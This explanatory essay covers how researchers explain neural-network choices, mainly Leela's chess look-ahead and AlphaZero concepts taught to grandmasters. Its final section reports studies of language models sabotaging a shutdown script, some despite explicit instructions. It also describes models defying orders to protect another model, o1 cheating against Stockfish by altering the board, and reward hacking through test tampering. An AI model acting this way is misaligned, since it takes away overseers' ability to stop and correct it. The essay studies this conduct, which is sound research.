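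The two heads learn from games that Leela plays against itself, with a search choosing each move. The policy head learns to predict how the search divided its visits among the possible moves, and the value head learns to predict the result of the game. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network in these studies learned from games an earlier Leela network had played.

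If the search is switched off, the program plays the move that the policy head gives the highest probability. It still plays well. Jenner and colleagues report a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

### Signs of looking ahead

Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. Each has a single winning line. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The checkmate is the third move, counting both players' turns. The researchers asked whether the network already represents the third move when it chooses the first.

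They altered each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the winning move no longer worked. They then ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced its numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered puzzle. In the tenth layer, replacing the numbers for the square where the third move lands had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. The effect was much smaller for most other squares. Even replacing the numbers for the most damaging of these squares in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

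They also found an attention head in the twelfth layer that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. The strength of that link is one number among about 1.5 million. Setting it to zero had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had a far smaller effect. A probe predicted with 92% accuracy where the third move would land, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

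This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult positions, but Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not work out how the network looks ahead. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found traces of the fifth move and, faintly, the seventh. He also found that when he altered squares that mattered to one promising line, the network often switched to another, which suggests that it considers more than one. The results varied a lot with the type of position. For example, the link in the twelfth layer mattered most when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved.

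### Reading a move at every layer

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the *logit lens*, a method first used on language models, to find which move the network favours at each stage of its computation. To read the network after its tenth layer, for example, they zeroed everything the later layers would add, kept the rescaling steps between layers, and passed the result to the policy head. The output is the move probabilities the network would give if its remaining layers added nothing.

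The policy head was trained to read only the last layer, so its readings from earlier in the network might have been meaningless. Sandmann and colleagues checked by having the readings play chess against each other. Their ratings rose from 351 before the first layer to around 1,000 in the middle layers, 1,670 at the second-last layer and 2,268 for the full network. In one puzzle that the network solves, the readings first favoured queen moves, then captures, then a check that loses the queen, then a rook move, and finally the winning knight sacrifice, with a probability of 88%.

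In other puzzles, the winning move was the favourite at some layer but not at the end. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They found 8,648 that were too hard for a weaker network. To be included, a puzzle also had to be one where the network, once someone had played the first move for it, gave each of its remaining winning moves a probability above 50%. In one, the side to move can capture on f1 with its queen and force checkmate on its next turn:

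| | Queen captures on f1 | Queen retreats to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, third-last layer | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| Probability, second-last layer | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Probability, final output | 5.8% | 37.0% |
| Value head's chance of winning after the move | 99.8% | 0.3% |

The network retreats the queen. This is fairly typical, since 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead of the winning one.

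### Had the network really found the win?

"Forgotten" implies that the network once knew the answer, but it may not have. More than three quarters of the winning moves are captures, and about as many are checks, so a weak player who always tries captures and checks first would often find the right move without knowing why it works. In the f1 puzzle, the queen's capture already ranked first after the first layer, with 46%, but the next three moves were also queen captures, and all three lose. At that point, the network probably favoured captures in general.

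Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles. The square of the third move again had an unusually large influence on the probability of the winning first move. By their criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the puzzles they could test this way. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In the f1 puzzle, cutting the one link in the twelfth layer reduced the capture's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

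It is harder to show that look-ahead made the winning move the favourite. The researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the winning move was still the favourite at the second-last layer. Cutting the link knocked the move out of first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other links instead. When they also cut a similar link in another head, the figure rose to 44.4%. These figures are minimums, because the information can travel by other routes. So in a substantial share of the forgotten puzzles, the network worked out the winning line and favoured the move because of it. In others, a general tendency to favour captures and checks may have been enough.

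### What the value head says about the move

Sandmann and colleagues also gave the value head two positions for each forgotten puzzle, one after the winning move and one after the move the network preferred. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the value head estimated a higher chance of winning after the winning move.

The value-based answer is therefore false for nearly all these choices when the network plays without search. It was also false for the umbrella program's actor, but that program took the worse action only because of an unlucky random draw. The chess network's choice involves no random draw. Its policy head gives the highest probability to a move that its value head, which uses the same 15 layers, rates as worse.

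The network didn't have these two ratings when it chose its move. Without search, it runs once, on the current position, and the 99.8% in the table exists only because someone played the capture and ran the network again. If the network never computed the values of its moves, they can't be why it chose one of them, so the value-based answer still fails. At the puzzle position itself, the two heads don't disagree. The value head gives an average winning chance of 21.6% for forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% for solved ones. In the f1 puzzle it gives 1.4%, although checkmate is two moves away.

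The low estimates at the puzzle position largely reflect the network's own habits. If a value function is accurate for a policy, the value of a position equals the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by how likely the policy is to move to each:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\,V^\pi(s \to m)$$

Here $s \to m$ is the position after move $m$, valued from the same player's side. For the forgotten puzzles, this average gives a winning chance of 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. The winning move contributes more than half of the average, about 12.8 percentage points, because it has an average probability of 16.9% and a winning chance of about 75.7% afterwards (0.169 × 0.757 ≈ 0.128). The value head's estimate is therefore about right for a player who will probably miss the win, but too low for the training games, where a search chose the moves and would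 nearly always have found the win.

### Adding search

Leela normally plays with a search much like AlphaGo's, but without rollouts. In the f1 puzzle, the capture has the fourth-highest probability, so the search should reach it quickly. The value head rates the position after the capture as a near-certain win and the positions after the alternatives as near-certain losses, so the search should then return to the capture.

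Sandmann and colleagues measured how much search the forgotten puzzles require. They also tested a version that takes its move probabilities from the second-last layer:

| Positions searched | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, final layer | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Solved, second-last layer | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

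The value-based answer is much more accurate when the program uses search. The program then evaluates the position after the winning move, and that evaluation outweighs the move's low probability. The answer can therefore be true or false for the same network, depending on how the program uses it.

The search also helps to show whether Leela's training taught it to avoid these wins. The bicycle that rode in circles did what its faulty reward function encouraged, and the policy head might likewise have learned to copy searches that favored quiet moves. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on every forgotten puzzle. On average, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the winning move, and in 99.4% of the puzzles that move had the most visits. The policy head would have learned to play the winning move if these positions had come up in training, but they very probably never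 did.

The network therefore errs because of what it learned from other positions. The second-to-last layer's probabilities were closer to the training target than the last layer's in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with only 7.3% of the solved ones. The last layer makes the network a much stronger player overall, but it makes the wrong correction in these positions.

### A shift towards safe play

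To describe that correction, Sandmann and colleagues used measures from Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess program whose programmers wrote its evaluation rules by hand. The rules score features such as the safety of each king and the threats each side is making. For a measure $c$ and a layer $\ell$, the researchers calculated

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ at that layer and $\Delta c_m$ is how much the move changes the measure. Suppose that an attacking move lowers the safety of one's own king by 30 points and a quiet move raises it by 20. A layer that gives the attack 70% scores 0.7 × (−30) + 0.3 × 20 = −15. If a later layer gives the attack only 20%, the score rises to 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 20 = 10.

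They applied this to 10,000 positions from ordinary computer chess games. The early and middle layers gave more weight to making threats and exposing the opponent's king. The last few layers shifted towards protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The shift coincides with the mistakes but may not cause them, so the researchers tried to reverse it. Using the ordinary games, they calculated which change to the 768 numbers for each square would most increase the network's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats. They then changed the numbers in the opposite direction at the second-to-last layer and let the network finish its computation. This *steering* made the network play the winning line in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. Changing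 the numbers in random directions had much less effect.

These results make safe play a good candidate for the cause, but with the same steering the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that it had not solved at any layer. No earlier layer had favoured the winning move in those puzzles, so steering does more than undo the last layer's correction. It may make the network more aggressive in general, which helps with puzzles because their solutions are often attacks.

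A related worry is that the measures merely pick out captures, checks and sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues found that measures that separated these kinds of move better tended to steer the network better. But three of the four safety-related measures steered it clearly better than this relationship predicted. The fourth, which measures the safety of the network's own king, helped only in the last layers.

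### Having a reason and acting on it

In 1963 Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a paper about the difference between having a reason and acting on it. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons could not be causes, and Davidson was mainly responsible for changing this. People often have many reasons for doing something, but only one of them is the reason they did it, and Davidson argued that only a causal account of reasons can explain the difference (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Donald Herbert Davidson*).

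For Davidson, a reason is a favourable attitude to some kind of action together with a belief that the action in question is of that kind, according to *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, a summary on a University of Notre Dame website. If the neighbour with the umbrella had two such reasons for carrying it, her operative reason was the one that made her pick it up.

It is doubtful that the chess network has attitudes or beliefs, but its record of a winning line is at least a consideration in favour of the winning move. In the forgotten puzzles, the network plays a different move. Someone who found the line leading to checkmate inside the network and looked no further would wrongly predict the capture on f1. Finding a good reason inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network acts on it.

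The record raises the probability of the capture, which would be even lower without the link in the twelfth layer, but something else outweighs it. This resembles weakness of will, in which a person judges one action to be better and does another. The resemblance is imperfect, because the value head rates the capture as better only when it is run on the position after the capture.

Davidson's distinction matters just as much when the network gets a puzzle right. It may represent the winning line and play its first move, but a general tendency to capture could have produced the same move. Cutting the link in that puzzle is one way to find out whether the represented line led to the move.

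A wish and a belief can cause an action without being the reason the person acted. The philosopher Brewer discusses a climber who desperately wants to be rid of the weight of the partner she holds on a rope. She realises that she could let go, and the thought unnerves her so much that her grip loosens and he falls. Her wish and her belief caused the fall, but she didn't drop him for that reason. A network's record of future moves could also affect its choice through a side effect, for example if large numbers on one square happened to disturb a later calculation. Jenner and colleagues found that the information passes from the third move's square to the first move's square. This makes a side effect less likely, because the network would need the information there to favour the first move on account of the third. Philosophers still disagree about how much causes can explain here, and *Reasons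 for Action* (2011) offers an alternative to Davidson's account.

### Is "it prefers safe play" an explanation?

"It prefers safe play" can't explain the network's quiet moves in these puzzles if it only summarises them. The steering experiment makes it more than a summary, because the researchers measured the tendency in ordinary games, weakened it, and saw the network choose differently in puzzles they hadn't used for the measurement. This partly explains why the network retreated its queen rather than capturing on f1, since in most puzzles of this kind it would have played the winning move if the tendency had been weaker.

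With a different foil, the preference for safe play no longer explains the network's choice. The network often does play sacrifices. In the general set, 26% of the puzzles it solves involve one, compared with 57% of those it forgets. Someone might ask why it rejected this sacrifice when it played a similar one in another puzzle. The preference for safe play was present both times, so under Lipton's Difference Condition it doesn't explain the difference. Explaining it would require an account of how the network weighs safety against a winning line, which Sandmann and colleagues say they do not have. They do know roughly where the change happens. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network keeps the solution until the final step of the last layer, a step that updates each square's numbers separately.

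The researchers also chose the word "safe" themselves. Stockfish's measures describe the board after a single move, and the network may be responding to features that match none of them. Researchers who looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero faced a similar problem, because the network may not use the concepts that people find natural.

Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the preference is a sensible generalisation from training that fails in rare positions where a sacrifice wins. This would be another kind of why-explanation, like the one for the CoinRun program, which ran right because running right had nearly always led to the coin. Their suggestion is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining. One could train a second network on games with many more winning sacrifices and see whether it forgets fewer puzzles, much as a few randomly placed coins changed what the CoinRun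 program did. It would also help to repeat the steering on other networks, because they found forgotten puzzles in several versions of Leela but tested the cause in only one.

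## AlphaZero's chess concepts, taught to grandmasters

Researchers have studied whether a chess network uses human concepts by examining AlphaZero, which trained without human games. One team looked for human concepts in the network. Another tested whether some of the world's best players could learn concepts found in it.

### Looking for human concepts

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used chess concepts to label about 100,000 positions from human games. Some concepts were measures from Stockfish 8, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers added 116 of their own, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They trained a separate probe for each concept, at each of the network's 20 layers and at many stages of training. They kept the probes simple and made them rely on few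 of a layer's 16,384 numbers, so that a probe could not compute the concept by itself.

Many concepts became readable from the network's activations quite suddenly, after about 32,000 of the million training steps. By 64,000 steps, a probe on the tenth layer accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. At about the same time, the network began to favour standard opening moves.

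Before he saw these results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a member of the team, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from 32,000 training steps won all 100 of its games against the version from 16,000. Kramnik attributed the losses to the earlier version's crude estimates of how much the pieces are worth. This agreed with the team's other measurements, in which piece values became important first, and king safety and mobility later.

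In 12 of the probes' worst errors, the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's rules can leave out a capture like this because its search will find it, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes it into account already.

### Present is not the same as used

Stockfish's "imbalance" measure scores combinations of pieces, such as having both bishops. Probes could recover it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last shared layer. When McGrath and colleagues predicted the value head's output from six concepts, imbalance contributed almost nothing. Someone who examined only the early layers might have listed it among AlphaZero's reasons. The network may still use it to compute something else.

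The other concepts predicted the value estimate better. When the researchers predicted it from only the number of pieces of each kind, the best-fitting weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn. But McGrath and colleagues say their method shows correlation, not causation.

The longer preprint by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), also titled *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, explains why causation is hard to test here. A probe may have found something that is only correlated with the concept. The usual way to check is to change the concept and keep everything else the same, but this is often impossible in chess. Suppose a queen is under attack and also shields its king from check. Moving the queen to safety puts the king in check, so any effect on the network could come from either change. One could edit the network's activity instead, as researchers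 did with the Sokoban program, but the edit might create a state that never occurs in normal play and disrupt everything computed from it.

Some choices also can't be explained by the position. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two replies to White's third move that many experts consider equally good. The team trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting numbers. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply a probability almost as high. All four saw the same position, so the difference must come from chance events in training.

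### From a line of play to a concept

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. Their best-known example is AlphaGo's move 37. They accept that AlphaZero chooses a line because it maximises the estimated value at each move, and they call this the "mathematical reason" for the choice. But they add that many conceptual explanations may fit the same choice. For example, the line might make the pieces more active or avoid losing one.

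They represent a concept as a direction in the network's activity. In practice this is a list of weights $v$, one for each number in a layer. Multiplying the numbers $z$ by their weights and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. To find a concept, the researchers take a line that AlphaZero's search prefers and an inferior line from the same position, and look for weights that satisfy

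$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is its activity after $t$ moves of the inferior one. Among the lists of weights that satisfy the inequality, they choose the one with the smallest total weight, which sets most weights to zero. If the plan is to prevent something, they reverse the inequality.

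Suppose a layer had only three numbers. Along the preferred line they were (2, 1, 4) and then (2, 2, 5), and along the inferior line they were (2, 3, 1) and then (3, 2, 2). The weights (0, 0, 1) pass because 4 is more than 1 and 5 is more than 2. The weights (0, 1, 0) fail at the first step because 1 is less than 3. The inequality also needs a margin, because otherwise weights that are all zero would always pass, much as a reward function of zero fits any behaviour.

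A layer has thousands of numbers, so many directions could satisfy just a few comparisons, and some will fit one position by accident. Schut and colleagues therefore compare the preferred line with several inferior ones that branch off at different moves, then filter the results.

They first require a concept to be *teachable*. They collect other positions where the same direction separates the preferred line from an inferior one. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that chooses the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of these positions. They train it to match the finished network's move probabilities in some of the positions and test it on the rest. Students trained this way improved more on the concept than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

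A concept must also be *novel*. The researchers tried to reconstruct each direction separately from patterns of activity typical of AlphaZero's games and from those typical of human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of 10,000 initial candidates, about 175 would pass both filters. Because the novelty test is based on games, it may still pass an idea that a grandmaster knows but that rarely appears in human games.

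### Four grandmasters

The students in the final experiment were four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve about four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with the lines that AlphaZero's search preferred, and finally tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers gave them no names or descriptions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

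| Player | Before studying | After studying | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The published table gives +6 for player 4, but 7 of 15 is 9 points higher than 6 of 16.)

Together the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). If the puzzles were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% or 3% of the time. They aren't fully independent, because each player attempted several puzzles on the same concept.

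Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, fell for two and stayed the same for three, and whole-number changes with this pattern and average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice 0.3, so the improvement is probably real.

The cause of the improvement is harder to establish. No comparison group studied something else between the two tests. The puzzles in the second test may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random. The players may also have learned only that these puzzles tend to have strange answers. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that top players already look for unobvious moves routinely. A better test would have some players study AlphaZero's lines for one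 concept and then solve puzzles on another. The researchers included a control of this kind for the computer students, but with four very busy champions they chose to cover more concepts instead. They call the result a proof of concept.

The scoring also measures agreement with AlphaZero, which isn't quite the same as good play. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes players who mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another, and a grandmaster who thought one of AlphaZero's moves, which led to a draw, was wrong in practice. A player who has to beat human opponents can have good reason to reject a move that an engine prefers.

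### A bishop that takes a detour

In one puzzle, White is about to make the ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, which follows the usual advice to develop one's pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero moves the same bishop to g5. If Black drives it away by pushing a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3, where the grandmaster had put it.

The detour leads to the same position as the other line, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn stands on h6. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points for 6 by the usual count. White gets the better game because Black's king is exposed with the pawn on h6, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were not there.

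The value-based answer is that g5 has a higher estimated value than e3. The pawn explains what that higher value consists of. It is also an ideal answer to why the bishop went to g5 rather than e3, because it is the only difference between the two positions. A player can use this explanation in other games by asking whether a seemingly harmless pawn move would make a later sacrifice work.

But the explanation comes almost entirely from AlphaZero's line of play and the researchers' analysis of it. The concept adds the claim that this puzzle has something in common with others, including one where White makes a quiet queen move to prepare an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces, but they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two examples share.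 The player who studied this concept still improved from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4.

In the preprint, the researchers amplified a concept's direction inside the network, and the network chose a different move. This is some evidence that the discovered directions can affect AlphaZero's choices, but it doesn't show that the direction, at its normal strength, caused AlphaZero to move the bishop to g5.

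### Understanding the reason or learning the pattern

The list of weights that defines a concept may accurately describe something in AlphaZero, but no chess player could use it. A grandmaster can use the example positions, by looking at a line and seeing what each move threatens. A beginner would probably learn nothing from the same lines. The audience therefore partly determines whether something works as an explanation, but not whether it is true of the program.

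An explanation also doesn't have to be in words for the asker to use it. Schut and colleagues deliberately avoided describing the concepts. They argue that any description of a new concept will make it sound like an old one, because words are tied to existing ideas, and that a truly new concept may need a new word. Chess teachers also often use puzzles to teach a theme.

Improved play is weak evidence that someone has understood a reason. The computer students also improved, though their training only brought their move probabilities closer to AlphaZero's. If better moves were enough to show understanding, we would have to say these networks understand too. A grandmaster might have learned to provoke a pawn move in certain positions without knowing why it helps.

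The grandmasters' written comments also provide evidence. One wrote that the quiet queen move stops a black knight from reaching a good square, protects a pawn and puts the queen on a better square for the coming sacrifice. This player clearly understood what the move was good for, but wrote the comment after seeing AlphaZero's line and explained the move in terms that players already had.

A more direct test would be to show a player the bishop puzzle with a pawn or piece moved so that a pawn on h6 no longer exposed Black's king, and ask whether the detour still makes sense. A player who had learned only the pattern would probably still move the bishop to g5, while one who understood the reason for the detour would see that it no longer applied. Strong players recognise many patterns without spelling them out, so the line between knowing a pattern and understanding it may not be sharp, but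 a player who can tell when a pattern stops working has learned a good part of the reason for it.

### Putting engine moves into words

Several projects from 2026 use language models to explain chess moves in familiar terms. These explanations are hard to check, because a fluent comment can be wrong.

QUEEN, the model in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), chooses moves and explains them. To assess the accuracy of its explanations, the researchers had it play 32 games against eight chess engines of different strengths. Its rating was more than 450 points above that of the next-best language model tested, but below Leela's. The paper attributes this shortfall to the difficulty of expressing an expert network's knowledge in language, which it calls "verbalization debt". But playing strength measures only the quality of QUEEN's moves, and a model could recommend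 an excellent move while giving a false reason for it.

*Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) checks the comments themselves, in part by testing whether they praise good moves and criticise bad ones. It judges a move by how much it lowers the player's estimated chance of winning, because losing a pawn's worth of advantage can ruin an even game but hardly matters in one that is already won. The researchers left out 60 of their 325 positions because the move was only slightly inaccurate, and human experts often disagree with the engine about such moves. A comment can still pass this test by giving the right verdict for the wrong reason.

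*Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) comes closer to checking reasons. It splits commentary into single claims, and a language model judges each one using tools that can play out a line or compare two moves in an engine. The test set has only 50 examples, chosen by strong players.

LLAMIA, the system in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), links the length of its comments to internal activity. It writes a paragraph about a move when features such as king safety change abruptly in that activity, and a single clause about a routine move. Another language model then grades the commentary.

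These checks can show that a move is good, a comment is true or the writing is good, but they can't establish that the stated reason produced the move. Suppose a commentator writes that AlphaZero moved its bishop to g5 to provoke a weakening pawn move to h6. An engine can confirm that the pawn move weakens Black's position. To find out whether this was AlphaZero's reason, researchers would have to give it an altered puzzle in which the pawn move does no harm, and see whether it still moves the bishop to g5.

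## Language-model agents and the motives behind their misbehaviour

AlphaZero can't put its reasons into words, but many recent language models write out long passages of reasoning before they act. When one of these models misbehaves, people can read what it wrote. Researchers have done this for models that disabled a shutdown mechanism and for hundreds of OpenAI's agents that broke into another company's servers. In both cases, people wanted to know the motive. The value-based explanation doesn't help here, because many language models have no value estimates.

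### Training without a critic

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. The network first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of existing text. Developers then often train it further by reinforcement learning, where the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the network is the policy. For a maths problem or a programming task, the reward usually comes only at the end, when an automatic check compares the answer with the correct one or tests the code. A language-model *agent* is a language model connected to tools, so that some of what it writes runs as commands on a computer.

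An actor-critic method would also train a critic to estimate the return from each unfinished text. This is expensive, and the estimates are hard to learn, because half a proof often doesn't show whether the other half will work. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with a method that needs no critic, *group-relative policy optimisation*. The model writes a group of $n$ answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others:

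$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which the two correct ones earn 1 and the others 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. If all eight are correct, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from that question.

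The group average replaces the critic's estimate, but it comes from finished answers and nobody keeps it after training. Unlike the umbrella program's actor, a model trained this way has no critic that rates its choices. An engineer could calculate a value for an unfinished text by having the model complete it a thousand times and averaging the rewards, but the model doesn't do this when it picks a token. Its network may have learned an internal estimate of its own success, which a probe might find, but the training method doesn't require one. OpenAI publishes little about how it trains its models, so some of the models below may have had critics in training.

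The method also gives the same advantage to every token in an answer, so if a correct answer contains a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too. Training also reinforces tampering with a programming test if the model passes that way and the automatic check doesn't detect it.

### Models that disabled a shutdown script

Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities and motives of AI systems, gave models simple maths problems to solve on a computer. After the third problem, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next one. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that, in the first experiments, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.

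The researchers then added an instruction to allow the shutdown. According to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*, OpenAI's o3 still sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, its codex-mini in 12 and its o4-mini in 1. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI always complied when given the instruction.

Not all later models complied. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown to finish the problems. Some models did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

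The models might be trying to preserve themselves or to finish the maths. Both motives fit the basic experiment, because a model that prevents the shutdown achieves both, much as the CoinRun program reached the coin and the end of the level together. The researchers tried to tell the motives apart by changing the wording. When they told the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again", every model they tested resisted more often. The researchers thought the models had probably recognised this situation as fictional, so the increase may not show self-preservation. When they wrote "allow the machine to be shut down" instead of "allow yourself to be shut down", only o3 resisted less.

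A team at Google DeepMind suspected a simpler cause. The instructions asked for two incompatible things, to solve all the problems and to permit a shutdown that would prevent this, without making clear which mattered more. The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions of the test:

| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
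| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing a shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

The team counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. A model that looked around first and then complied counted as a failure, so Gemini's 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs.

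The last row is the best evidence against self-preservation. A model that wanted to keep running would have as much reason to resist after the maths as before it. The two versions differ in whether work remained, so under Lipton's Difference Condition the unfinished work helps explain the resistance and a wish to survive does not. Gemini's written reasoning also supports this explanation. When it failed to comply, it wrote about needing to complete its task or save its progress. In many of these runs it also wrote that dealing with the shutdown might be the real puzzle.

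None of this rules out a weak preference for survival that instructions easily override. Full compliance in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a resistance rate of up to about 0.3%.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade, also attributes the resistance to a strong drive to complete tasks rather than to a survival drive. But he disagrees about how much the clearer prompt explains. Some of the models his team tested still resisted when given the same instruction, and he argues that finding a prompt that removes a behaviour doesn't show why the behaviour occurred.

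*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports mixed results from attempts to remove the ambiguity in the instructions. Codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests despite a fairly clear instruction to allow one "even if you have not completed the task".

The two explanations are partly answers to different questions. The wording of the instructions explains why Gemini hesitated in one version of the test but complied in another, since little else differed. Ambiguity can't fully explain why a model with conflicting instructions favoured the maths over the shutdown, because an ambiguous instruction doesn't favour either side. A drive to finish tasks would explain that choice, but like the chess network's preference for safe play, such a drive explains little unless it also predicts behaviour elsewhere or has a known origin in training.

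Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* describes pitting OpenAI's o1 against Stockfish at chess. The model tried to win by changing the position on the board or disabling its opponent, rather than simply playing. Palisade thinks that current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks. This is plausible, because an answer that gets round an obstacle and finishes the task earns the full reward, while one that stops early earns nothing. Finishing is also what the user wants in most training tasks, so training gives a model little reason to distinguish between completing a task and doing what the user wants.

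A commenter on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* made the idea more specific, suggesting that the models act as if they were still in training and an automatic grader would score them at the end. If so, describing the shutdown as part of the grading should remove the resistance. The commenter rewrote the instructions to say that the model would earn points for the task unless it received a shutdown notice, in which case it would earn points only if the shutdown happened. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided the shutdown, and codex-mini avoided it once. Adding a line similar to "you will never run again" made almost no difference. The commenter had adjusted the wording using o4-mini and codex-mini, so their results are less reliable than o3's.

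Another commenter pointed out that "acts as if there were a grader" covers several motives. A model might assume that a grader exists. It might complete tasks that look graded even without assuming a grader exists, as some people do what a dead relative would have wanted. Or it might have some further aim and treat a good grade as the safest way to achieve it. Strong evidence that no one is grading should change the behaviour in the first and third cases but not in the second, though no one in the discussion tested this.

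A drive to finish tasks also can't explain all of this misbehaviour. Fortune (2026) reports on a working paper from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which researchers gave seven models a task that would shut down another AI model. To protect that model, the seven models defied their orders. A drive to finish tasks should have made them carry out the shutdown.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

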